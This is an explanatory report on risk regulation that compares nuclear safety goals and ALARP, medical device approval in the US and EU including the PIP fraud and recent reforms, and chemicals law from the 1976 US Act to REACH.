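The NRC first set numerical goals for reactor safety in 1986, when it adopted two health objectives. For people living within about a mile of a plant, the average risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. About 5 in 10,000 Americans then died in accidents each year and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the objectives equal annual risks of about 5 in 10 million for prompt death and 2 in a million for fatal cancer. They are policy goals and have never been legal limits.

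Checking the health objectives directly requires modelling the weather, the evacuation and the spread of radiation. The NRC's staff therefore adopted simpler benchmarks for existing types of reactor: a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radioactivity early in an accident. White finds in *Risk Metrics*, a paper for the think tank Nuclear Innovation Alliance, that these figures are significantly conservative, so a plant might miss a benchmark and still meet the health objectives.

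The United States has slightly fewer than 100 reactors. If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected number of accidents would be 100 × 1/10,000 = 0.01 a year, or one a century. There would be about a 37% chance of no accident in a given century and a 26% chance of two or more.

The world's commercial plants have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and had three accidents with severe core damage, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima, where three reactors melted. At the benchmark rate of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years, the expected number is two and the chance of three or more is about one in three, so the record is consistent with it. Counting each reactor separately gives a higher rate of five in 20,000, or 1 in 4,000, although the three at Fukushima shared a cause. Including lesser fuel melts, like the one near Detroit, would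 raise the rate further. The accidents also differed greatly in severity, from Three Mile Island, which released very little radioactivity, to Chernobyl, which contaminated large parts of Europe.

Operating experience cannot yet confirm the benchmark either, because by the rule of three, that would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident. A new design has no operating record, so the regulator has to rely on the analysis.

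### Britain: the site licence and ALARP

After a fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, Parliament required companies to hold a licence for each nuclear site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now issues these licences and attaches 36 standard conditions. American regulators have traditionally written detailed technical rules, whereas British regulators set broader goals and make the company show in a safety case how its plant meets them. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The company must keep the safety case up to date, and the ONR can hold up a project at agreed points, for example before fuel arrives on the site.

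The company must reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP. The meaning of this phrase comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed on him. The Coal Board had not propped up that section and argued that supporting all its roads would be too expensive. Lord Justice Asquith said that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The employer must compare the risk with the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave the risk alone only if these are grossly disproportionate to it. The Board had to prove this, and it lost because it had not made the comparison for the place where the man died.

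ONR inspectors also use numerical risk levels from the regulator's *Safety Assessment Principles* (2014, revised in 2020). For anyone living near a site, the upper level is a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of being killed by an accident there, and the lower level is 1 in a million. For an accident that kills 100 people or more, the levels are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year. The ONR expects a new plant to meet at least the upper level. Inspectors will not usually press for more below the lower level, but the operator must still by law do whatever is reasonably practicable.

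Suppose a filter would cut the frequency of a large release from 1 in 100,000 a year to 1 in a million, and that such a release would do £20 billion of harm. The filter would prevent 0.000009 × £20 billion = £180,000 of expected harm a year, or £7.2 million over 40 years if later years count as much as earlier ones. If the filter costs £10 million, it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test, but under ALARP the company must install it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If it costs £100 million, about 14 times the benefit, the company can refuse.

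The cases in between are harder, because no statute says how large a disproportion counts as gross. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, which used to regulate nuclear sites, gives starting points of twice the benefit for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. For this filter, those multiples give cost ceilings of £14.4 million and £72 million. Some applications of ALARP leave out the multiple. Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) assess a machine-learning tool for inspecting welds in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* and choose whichever option has the lowest expected cost. This treats a pound spent on precaution as equal to a pound of expected harm, which is less demanding than the test in *Edwards*.

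Britain also punishes failures after the event. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 makes it a crime to expose the public to a risk that it was reasonably practicable to avoid, and section 40 requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. This resembles the procedures defence, but the prosecutor need not show that anyone was hurt, and the defendant is often a company that already holds a licence.

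### Why regulators cap claims for software

Computers now shut reactors down in an emergency, so a safety case has to include an estimate of how often those computers might fail. Pumps and valves wear out, and engineers can estimate their failure rates from long experience with similar parts. Software fails because of design mistakes, and it fails every time the circumstances that expose a mistake occur. A second copy does not help, because it contains the same mistake.

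Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA explained the resulting problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Engineers want the computers that fly an aircraft to fail less than once in a billion hours. Testing one computer for that long would take about 114,000 years, and testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century. One proposed shortcut is to have separate teams write different programs and take a majority vote of the programs' outputs, on the assumption that the programs will seldom be wrong together. Butler and Finelli replied that showing this independence would require the same tests that the shortcut was supposed to avoid. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already found evidence against it in 1986, when 27 programs written by different programmers to the same specification failed together far more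 often than chance would predict.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that if a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, an observer who started with no firm view of its reliability should give it only about an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. Mathematical proofs and careful development give further reasons for confidence, but nobody has the data to turn those reasons into a failure rate, so they cannot justify a claim thousands of times stronger than the tests support.

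Nuclear regulators therefore limit how much reliability a company can claim for its software, however good the software is. Several European regulators and safety bodies have agreed a common position that assessors should treat with extreme caution any claim that a single software-based system will fail less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, supporting that figure takes 30,000 tests without a failure, which is practicable if the tests are realistic. If the plant needs a lower failure rate, its designers can add a backup that uses different technology. A hard-wired backup that fails once in 1,000 demands would bring the combined rate down to 1 in 10 million if the two systems failed independently. The same limits apply when people use nuclear methods for other kinds of software. Researchers have begun to do this for frontier AI, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk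 Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026).

### Who pays after an accident

Under the British Nuclear Installations Act 1965, a licensed operator must compensate victims whether or not it was at fault. Proof that it followed every licence condition is no defence, which makes this liability stricter than a failure-to-prevent offence. Victims can claim only against the operator, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the accident, so they need not work out whom to sue and suppliers need not each buy insurance against the same disaster. The operator must hold insurance or other funds to cover its liability. In return, the law caps this liability. A new cap of €700 million took effect in 2022 and rises each year until it reaches €1.2 billion.

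The United States reached a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Claims proceed under state law, but operators must waive most of their defences after a serious accident. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance. If that runs out, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial interest in how safely the others operate.

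Critics regard the cap as a subsidy, since the operator does not pay for the worst accidents it might cause. In Japan, where the operator's liability is unlimited, compensation for Fukushima has passed 10 trillion yen, roughly four times the American pool, and the company could pay it only with government support. Defenders of the cap reply that no private firm could insure an unlimited loss, and that an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company is worth little. Liability therefore cannot deter the largest accidents very well, because a company cannot lose more than it has, and this is one of the better arguments for requiring a licence.

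### Cost and delay

Nuclear regulation has prompted an argument similar to the one over the drug lag. NuScale, an American company, says it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour on its application for a small reactor, and the NRC's technical review took about three and a half years. Some earlier spending may not have improved safety. In 1985 the head of the NRC's own reform task force complained that past backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might in some instances have made plants less safe. GAO, Congress's audit office, described backfits that utilities believed they had to accept to get a licence, although the NRC had not analysed the costs and benefits. The commission that investigated Three Mile Island made the opposite complaint, that the NRC did not systematically consider whether older plants needed improvement.

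Delay can also cause deaths if people burn coal instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution between 1971 and 2009.

Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that "soft" costs, such as supervising labour, made up more than half of the rise in the cost of building American reactors between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules explained only part of that increase. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia were licensed in 2012 and opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the planned cost. Most of that delay therefore came after licensing. NuScale's first customers cancelled their project in 2023 because the expected price of its electricity had risen, although the NRC had approved the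 design. Faster licensing would help, but this evidence suggests that it would not by itself make nuclear power cheap.

### Part 53 and the 2025 order

In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write licensing rules that would suit any type of reactor, because the existing ones assumed a design cooled by ordinary water. The resulting rules, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Companies can still use the older routes instead, according to *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

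Part 53 makes risk assessment central, whereas the older routes use it to supplement fixed rules. Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear What Part 53 Previews for Future Rulemakings* reports that applicants propose their own overall risk measures and targets, and demonstrate that the design protects the public. The NRC's guide to the rule, *Part 53*, explains that applicants no longer have to show that the plant can survive the failure of any single component. They may also propose a reactor in a densely populated area if they compare the risks to society with the benefits. NRC officials expect reviews to take 18 months or less and think the cost of applying could fall by half, according to Nuclear Engineering International (2026).

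*Part 53*, a commentary by the Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, objects that the rule does not clearly define "safe enough". The rule refers to the health objectives of 1986 but does not make them binding. This gives designers flexibility but leaves them unsure what they have to prove. The public may also find it harder to hold the NRC to a consistent standard, since two applicants could propose different targets.

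Separately, Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, requires the NRC to revise all its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, reported in July on a 553-page proposal to carry out much of this. The proposal, as summarised in the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, includes a general licence to begin construction, subject to conditions, as soon as the agency has formally accepted an application for review. A company could therefore start building before the agency had made any finding about its particular plant, whereas in the 1961 case the commission had made a tentative safety finding before the main construction began. This makes Douglas's worry about momentum more pressing. The NRC estimates that the changes would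 save itself and the industry a net $1.86 billion before discounting.

The overhaul was still a proposal in late October 2026, but the agency has finished some smaller pieces. On 22 October it adopted a rule that lets applicants reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE* reports that opponents feared this would weaken independent civilian review. The NRC replied that applicants must still meet every existing requirement. A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for contested hearings, usually within schedules of 12 or 18 months, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Another, published on 17 November, limits the advisory committee on reactor safety to the reviews the statute requires. It takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency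 receives significant objections by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The Supreme Court had listed the committee's public report among the safeguards that justified letting construction begin near Detroit.

None of these rules changes the statute, so the NRC must still find that a reactor provides adequate protection. Under the 1987 decision, it may not lower that standard to save money. The agency says it considered the economic and national security benefits of more nuclear power when it drafted the overhaul. It may lawfully consider those benefits when it simplifies procedures or reconsiders optional precautions, but a court might object if they influenced its judgment of what protection is adequate.

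The quality of the reviews will also depend on who does them. The NRC has been losing staff unusually fast, and the White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more posts. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were the most experienced staff, and that interns and fellows would replace them.

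## Medical device approval since 1976

Nuclear regulators examine a small number of very dangerous plants, but device regulators have to review thousands of new products a year, from tongue depressors to artificial hearts. Running a clinical trial for every low-risk device would waste a great deal of money, so American and European law sorts devices into risk classes and requires more proof for the higher ones.

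### The Dalkon Shield and the three American classes

Before 1976, American companies could sell most devices without showing that they were safe. In 1971 the A.H. Robins Company began selling the Dalkon Shield, an intrauterine contraceptive, and more than two million American women had one fitted. Its string was a bundle of fine fibres inside a sheath, and bacteria could climb between the fibres into the womb. Women suffered pelvic infections, infected miscarriages and infertility, and some died. Robins stopped American sales in 1974 and filed for bankruptcy in 1985, facing thousands of lawsuits.

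Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which put each type of device into one of three classes. Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only follow general rules, such as those on manufacturing and labelling. Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, must also meet special controls, such as a performance standard. Class III devices, such as replacement heart valves, sustain life, are important for preventing serious harm to health or may pose an unreasonable risk, and the controls for the lower classes cannot give reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. A new type of device falls into class III automatically until the FDA decides otherwise, so its maker faces the strictest class even when little is known about the device's risks.

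A class III device normally needs premarket approval, and to get it the company submits its studies, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA weighs the device's benefits against its risks, as it does for drugs. It once approved a heart pump for children with failing hearts even though fewer than half of the children who used it survived.

The evidence for a device is often weaker than for a drug. *From Registry to Reality*, a commentary on device registries, describes the data behind premarket approvals as inconsistent in quality and notes that only a minority of makers have to run randomised, blinded, controlled trials. Some of this has practical causes, since surgeons always know which hip implant they are using and few patients would agree to a sham operation.

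### The 510(k) route and the chain of equivalence

Congress allowed devices already on sale in 1976 to stay on the market until the FDA called for evidence about them. To let newcomers compete, it also allowed companies to sell new devices that were substantially equivalent to old ones. Under section 510(k) of the drug and device statute, a company notifies the FDA at least 90 days before it starts selling such a device and names the earlier device, known as the predicate.

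The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate device. If their technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question. Laboratory tests are often enough to show this. The company still bears the burden of proof, but it has to prove that the new device is similar to the predicate.

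The 510(k) process became the main route to market. In 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices this way and gave premarket approval to 32, according to figures the Supreme Court cited in 2008. In an earlier case, the Court said the average review took 20 hours for a 510(k) notification and 1,200 hours for a premarket approval.

A device that the FDA has cleared can serve as the predicate for the next one, so small differences can add up. Suppose an original surgical mesh seriously injures 1% of patients, and each new version injures 10% more patients than the last. A laboratory test could easily miss such a difference. Even a clinical trial would need more than 160,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the first increase, from 1% to 1.1%. After ten versions the rate is 1% × 1.1^10, or about 2.6%, and after twenty it is 6.7%. Each comparison may have been made honestly,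 but nobody compared the twentieth version with the original. The procedure would not have distinguished these changes from equally small improvements.

The FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip joint made by DePuy, without a clinical trial. Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg later traced its ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades, and found that surgeons had stopped using some of the early metal-on-metal joints because of poor results. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British registry data showed that about one patient in eight had needed the joint replaced within five years. In 2016 the FDA began to require premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements.

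The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, recommended in 2011 that the government replace 510(k), because comparing a device with one that nobody has properly tested cannot establish safety. It said it was not calling the devices already on the market unsafe. The FDA kept 510(k). The route suits products that improve through many small changes, since a company would make fewer changes if it had to run a trial for each one. Its weakness is greatest when the first device in the chain never went through a trial and the later ones are implants, which are hard to remove.

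### Europe's private certifiers

The European directive of 1993 set up a different system, in which no central agency approves devices. A device has to meet essential requirements on matters such as toxicity, sterility and electrical safety. The maker collects its evidence in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. Devices are divided into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III), and for most devices in class I, the lowest, nobody but the maker checks the file before sale.

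Makers of devices in the higher classes need a certificate from a notified body, which is in most cases a private firm that a national authority has designated. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and checks a sample of the technical files for medium-risk devices and every file for the most dangerous ones. The maker chooses the notified body and pays its fees, so a body known to be strict may lose customers to a more lenient one.

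A 2017 regulation, applied since May 2021, kept this structure but tightened the rules. Makers of implants and class III devices must normally run a clinical investigation. They can avoid this by claiming equivalence to a competitor's device, but only if a contract gives them full access to the competitor's technical file. American law has no such requirement. For the riskiest implants, an expert panel can review the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence, but the notified body can overrule the panel if it explains why.

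Outsiders have found it hard to judge how well the certifiers work. *Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* quotes an email in which a notified body declined to share clinical data because it was commercially sensitive. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, reports that Heneghan and colleagues asked the makers of 192 devices withdrawn or recalled in Britain who had certified each device and on what clinical evidence. Only four makers supplied the data.

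### Risk reduction "as far as possible" and ISO 14971

The 2017 regulation requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. For example, thicker insulation on a pacemaker wire makes the wire less likely to break, but also stiffer and more likely to pierce the heart. The maker should stop adding insulation when the danger of piercing outweighs the danger of breakage.

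The definition does not mention cost. The 2012 European edition of the main risk standard stated that European law did not let device makers weigh costs against safety, which British nuclear operators may do under ALARP. Taken literally, that would require a company to pay for any safety improvement, whatever the cost. The regulation softens this duty by judging devices against the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a maker is not expected to achieve what nobody in the industry can.

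Most makers organise this work according to ISO 14971, an international standard first published in 2000 and last revised in 2019. The standard defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation as one in which people are exposed to a hazard, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity.

Take a pump that delivers morphine. The maker first writes a plan that includes its criteria for acceptable risk, and describes the intended use and any misuse it can reasonably foresee. The morphine is a hazard. A hazardous situation arises if a sticking key turns a nurse's entry of 5 into 55, and the harm is that the patient stops breathing. If the wrong rate occurs in 1 of 10,000 infusions, and 1 in 50 of those patients is seriously harmed before anyone notices, the risk is

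1/10,000 × 1/50 = 1 in 500,000 infusions.

If the risk fails the criteria, the maker must reduce it. It should try a safer design first, then protective measures such as alarms, and use warnings only for the risk that remains. A built-in dose limit that catches 95% of the errors would cut the risk to 1 in 10 million. The maker must verify that the limit works and check whether it creates new risks, such as blocking a high dose for a patient who needs one. If the remaining risk is too high and further reduction is not practicable, the maker may accept it only if the medical benefits outweigh it.

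Finally, the maker judges the overall residual risk, because many small risks can add up to a large one. If the pump had 200 separate risks of 1 in 10 million, each acceptable, the combined risk would be about 1 in 50,000. After the device goes on sale, the maker has to collect information from users and reopen the analysis if its estimates were wrong.

ISO 14971 contains no threshold for acceptable risk, so each manufacturer sets its own, although a notified body can challenge it. Manufacturers' estimates of the probability of harm may also be little better than guesses, especially for software. IEC 62304, the companion standard for medical software, therefore has manufacturers assume that the software will fail when they decide how rigorously to develop it. Nuclear regulators cap reliability claims for much the same reason.

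### The PIP fraud and the Schmitt ruling

A French company, Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), obtained European certification for breast implants containing medical-grade silicone gel. It then filled most of them with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. More than 300,000 women around the world received PIP implants, which ruptured more often than other brands. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. In 2013, a court sentenced the company's founder to four years in prison.

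PIP's notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German firm. It visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined the company's business records or tested the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who received PIP implants in 2008 and later had them removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not buying enough of the approved gel.

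The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in February 2017. It held that the 1993 directive did not impose a general duty on notified bodies to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But a notified body that has evidence that a device may not comply must take all the steps necessary to find out whether it does. The Court also held that notified bodies act to protect patients, and left it to national law whether a patient can sue one that has failed in its duties.

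The German Federal Court of Justice dismissed Schmitt's claim later that year because TÜV Rheinland had received no warning signs that would have required it to investigate. In 2021 a Paris appeal court held the firm liable for negligence towards many other women.

The ruling gave certifiers little incentive to look for problems, because a certifier that examined less was less likely to find the evidence that would oblige it to examine more. The 2017 regulation addresses this by requiring an unannounced audit at least once every five years, with tests on a sample of devices. The fraud also showed that, in any regime that relies on a file, even a careful study of the design reveals little about safety if the factory makes something else.

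### Safety alerts after European and American approval

European patients used to get many devices before American patients did. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, found that Europe authorised the heart treatments they examined three to seven years before the United States. Only 7 of the 27 European devices in their sample also had FDA approval. Nobody would tell them what evidence the notified bodies had seen, so they substituted Austrian assessments made at about the same time.

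Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016), in *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, followed 309 novel heart, orthopaedic and neurological devices that received the CE mark between 2005 and 2010. They searched for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016 and found them for 62 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe (27%), compared with 11 of the 77 approved first in the United States (14%). After adjusting for factors such as device type and company size, they estimated that the rate of alerts and recalls was 2.9 times as high for devices approved first in Europe. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 6.2, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher than that estimate.

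It is hard to say how much of the difference the European rules caused. The group approved first in Europe includes 103 devices that had no American approval, and companies may have taken their riskier products to Europe because approval there was easier. The trade magazine 24x7 questioned why a device that both authorities eventually approved should be worse for having reached Europe first. One possible answer is that the FDA could already see how devices had performed in Europe when it decided, so some faults came to light before American sales began, which would mean that European patients were in effect taking part in the test.

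Alerts are also an imperfect measure of harm. According to the systematic review that described Heneghan's study, makers in Britain issued 62 safety notices in 2006 and 757 in 2010, while the number of alerts from the regulator stayed roughly level. Much of the rise must reflect changes in reporting habits, since devices did not become twelve times as dangerous in four years. The CE marks in Hwang and colleagues' sample all predate the 2017 regulation. Their result is good evidence that the two old systems let through different devices, but weaker evidence about how many injuries a stricter European check would have prevented.

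They also found that companies had published the results of the main trial for only 37 of the 75 most innovative devices. Whichever authority approves a device first, doctors cannot weigh its benefits against its risks without seeing the evidence.

### Predetermined change control plans

Approval applies to a particular version of a device. A company normally has to apply to the FDA again for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for machine-learning software, which developers may want to retrain every few months as they gather data.

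In December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The company can then make the changes in the plan without a new application. FDA guidance finalised in December 2024 recommends that plans for AI-enabled devices have three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the software, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and how the changes affect one another.

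The plan for software that looks for strokes on brain scans, for example, might let the company retrain it on images from new scanners, provided that the new version still detects at least 90% of strokes on a test set kept separate from the training data. The plan would not let the company add tumour detection, because that is a new intended use.

If the new version finds 184 of 200 strokes, its score is 92%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 88% to 96%, so the plan should specify whether the score or the lower end of the interval has to reach 90%. If the developers use the same 200 scans to judge twenty successive updates, they may choose versions that happen to suit those scans.

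When a device with such a plan serves as the predicate for a later device, the FDA must compare the later device with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. Congress added this rule to guard against the drift that 510(k) allows. The FDA still trusts the company to run the tests properly and to hold back an update that fails. It can inspect the company's records, but often only after patients have begun using the new version.

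### When approval blocks a lawsuit

In the United States, approval of a device can protect its maker from lawsuits by people the device injures. The 1976 amendments forbid states to impose safety requirements on a device that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court considered whether this prohibition also stops injured patients from suing under state law.

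A Medtronic balloon catheter burst while Charles Riegel's doctor was using it to open a blocked artery. The device had premarket approval. Its label advised against using it in arteries like Riegel's, and the doctor had inflated it beyond the stated maximum pressure. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery, and he and his wife sued over the catheter's design, manufacture and labelling.

The Court ruled against them eight to one. It reasoned that a verdict that the catheter should have had a safer design would impose a requirement on Medtronic that the FDA had not. Justice Scalia added that a jury sees the patient a device has injured, but not the patients it has helped. Justice Ginsburg dissented, doubting that Congress had meant to take away patients' right to sue when it passed a law to protect them after the Dalkon Shield.

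A patient can still sue if the maker broke federal requirements and state law gives a remedy for the same breach, so a company that secretly changed its materials, as PIP did, could not rely on its approval. Most devices cleared through 510(k) get much less protection from lawsuits. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed a suit over a pacemaker wire because the FDA had found only that the wire was equivalent to an earlier device and had not set safety requirements for it.

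The Court treated drugs differently in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). A clinic treating Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, for a migraine injected her with Phenergan, Wyeth's anti-nausea drug. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and surgeons amputated her forearm. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned of this danger but did not rule out the clinic's method of injection. A jury awarded Levine $7.4 million, which the trial court reduced to account for earlier settlements.

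The Supreme Court upheld the verdict six to three. Congress had passed no clause for prescription drugs like the one for devices, and FDA rules let a drug maker strengthen a warning without prior permission. Wyeth could therefore have obeyed both federal and state law, unless there was clear evidence that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. The majority added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits can reveal unknown hazards.

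The results differ because the statutes differ; the FDA reviewed Phenergan no less seriously than the catheter. A legislature that sets up a pre-market regime can therefore decide whether approval ends the company's liability. The rule in *Riegel* gives companies more certainty, but it leaves some patients without compensation and removes a motive to improve a device after approval. The rule in *Wyeth* keeps that motive but lets a jury second-guess the regulator. Under European law, a CE certificate does not bar claims against the maker.

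### The waiting times and the European reform

The 2017 regulation required makers to have existing devices certified again under the stricter rules, and the certifiers could not keep up. Some makers withdrew products, and the EU has repeatedly extended the deadlines, which are now the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's class. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) lists uncertainty for companies and delays for patients among the problems that led to the current reform.

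The latest full count comes from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), which surveyed all 53 notified bodies. By the end of February 2026 they had received 32,898 applications under the regulation and issued 18,010 certificates. The difference of nearly 15,000 overstates the backlog, because the applications include 9,724 for changes to existing certificates and others that the notified bodies refused or the manufacturers withdrew.

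About half of the notified bodies that issue certificates covering both a quality system and a product take 13 to 18 months to do so after the contract is signed, and another 41% take longer. Makers cause some of the delay by submitting incomplete applications. Only 14 of 52 notified bodies said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. Notified bodies have refused only about 3% of applications, most often because the device fell outside their remit or the file was incomplete. They rarely cited a lack of resources.

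The pressure may be easing. Team-NB, the notified bodies' trade association, reports in *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026) that its members' total certificates under the regulation rose from 9,683 at the end of 2024 to 13,953 a year later, a slightly smaller increase than the year before. Eglovitch (2026), in *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates*, reports that notified bodies have cut staff because they have less work. Applications may rise again as the deadlines approach.

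In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the regulation. Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would review them periodically according to risk. According to Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026*, routine audits would take place every two years, some software would move to a lower risk class, and makers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report certain serious incidents. A maker could also claim equivalence to a competitor's device without a contract for access to that device's technical file. According to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*, it might have to rely on publicly available data for the comparison. This change would bring Europe closer to the American 510(k) route and weaken a safeguard against the same kind of drift.

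National governments broadly support the proposal. The Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), notes that several of them were nonetheless cautious about the cumulative effect of so many simplifications. The Commission had not carried out an impact assessment, reasoning that the key features of the law would stay the same.

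The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee wants to allow certain updates without a full new assessment and to remove requirements for AI-enabled devices that duplicate those of the EU's AI Act. It also asks the Commission to write rules suited to such devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December and could then begin negotiations with the Council. The 2017 rules remain in force until the two agree.

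## Chemicals law: from the 1976 US Act to the EU rule of no data, no market

A medical device has a stated use, but a chemical company may sell one solvent to hundreds of customers who put it in paint, glue or cleaning fluid. Tens of thousands of chemicals were on sale before any general law required testing. The United States and the European Union made different parties responsible for finding out which were dangerous.

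### The 1976 Act and the asbestos ban

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left most of the work of assessing chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). About 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market. A company had to notify the EPA 90 days before making a new chemical, and could generally go ahead if the agency did nothing. American drug law had worked in much the same way after 1938, except that drug companies had to submit safety tests, while chemical companies had to submit only what they already knew. GAO reported in 2005 that about 85% of the notices to the EPA contained no health data.

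The EPA could order a company to run tests, but it usually had to find first that the chemical might present an unreasonable risk, which itself required some evidence of danger. By 2005 the agency had required tests of fewer than 200 of the 62,000 older chemicals. Companies had little reason to test voluntarily, since a test might reveal something they would then have to report.

Asbestos should have been an easy case, because doctors had known for decades that it caused lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA began work on a rule in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that no level of exposure was free of risk. In 1989 it banned almost all asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if future benefits were discounted, and would cost $450 million to $800 million, roughly $2 million to $5 million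 a life.

Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, threw out most of the ban. The Act required the agency to use the "least burdensome requirements" that would protect people adequately. The court interpreted this to mean that the EPA had to start with the mildest measure, such as a warning label, assess its costs and benefits, and move to a harsher one only if the milder one was inadequate. The EPA had assessed only a total ban and no further regulation, not the options in between. An agency with five milder measures to consider for each of 30 products would need 150 such analyses before it could ban them all.

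Some of the court's other criticisms were fair. The EPA had refused to weigh the dangers of substitutes, even those it knew could cause cancer, so it could not be sure the ban would make workers safer. It had also counted only the lives saved before 2000. Asbestos diseases take decades to appear, so this probably understated the benefits, and it made some parts of the ban look very expensive. For example, the ban on asbestos pipe would have saved about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each.

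The EPA asked the court which parts of its asbestos rule remained. The court had allowed it to ban products that companies no longer made, and that part survived (Environmental Law Reporter, 1992). Rothschild (2024) notes that the EPA never tried to ban another chemical under the original Act after 1991. The agency had failed to meet the burden of proof for asbestos after ten years of work, so it had little hope of meeting it for a chemical that nobody had studied.

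### What registration under REACH requires

With REACH, the European Parliament and Council put the burden on companies instead. Under Article 5, *No data, no market* (2006), companies must register old chemicals as well as new ones. They had until 2010 to register most of the substances they made or imported in the largest amounts, and until 2018 to register those in the smallest. In total, they registered more than 20,000 substances.

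The amount of data depends on how much of the substance each company makes or imports in a year:

- From 1 tonne, the company generally reports basic properties such as flammability, whether the substance irritates the skin or damages bacterial genes, and how poisonous it is to water fleas and algae. Some older substances need less.
- From 10 tonnes, it adds a study in which animals receive repeated doses for 28 days, a first screening for harm to reproduction, and a chemical safety report.
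- From 100 tonnes, it adds a 90-day animal study and a study of harm to the foetus.
- From 1,000 tonnes, it may have to add a second foetal study in another species, a fuller study of reproduction and, in some cases, a cancer study.

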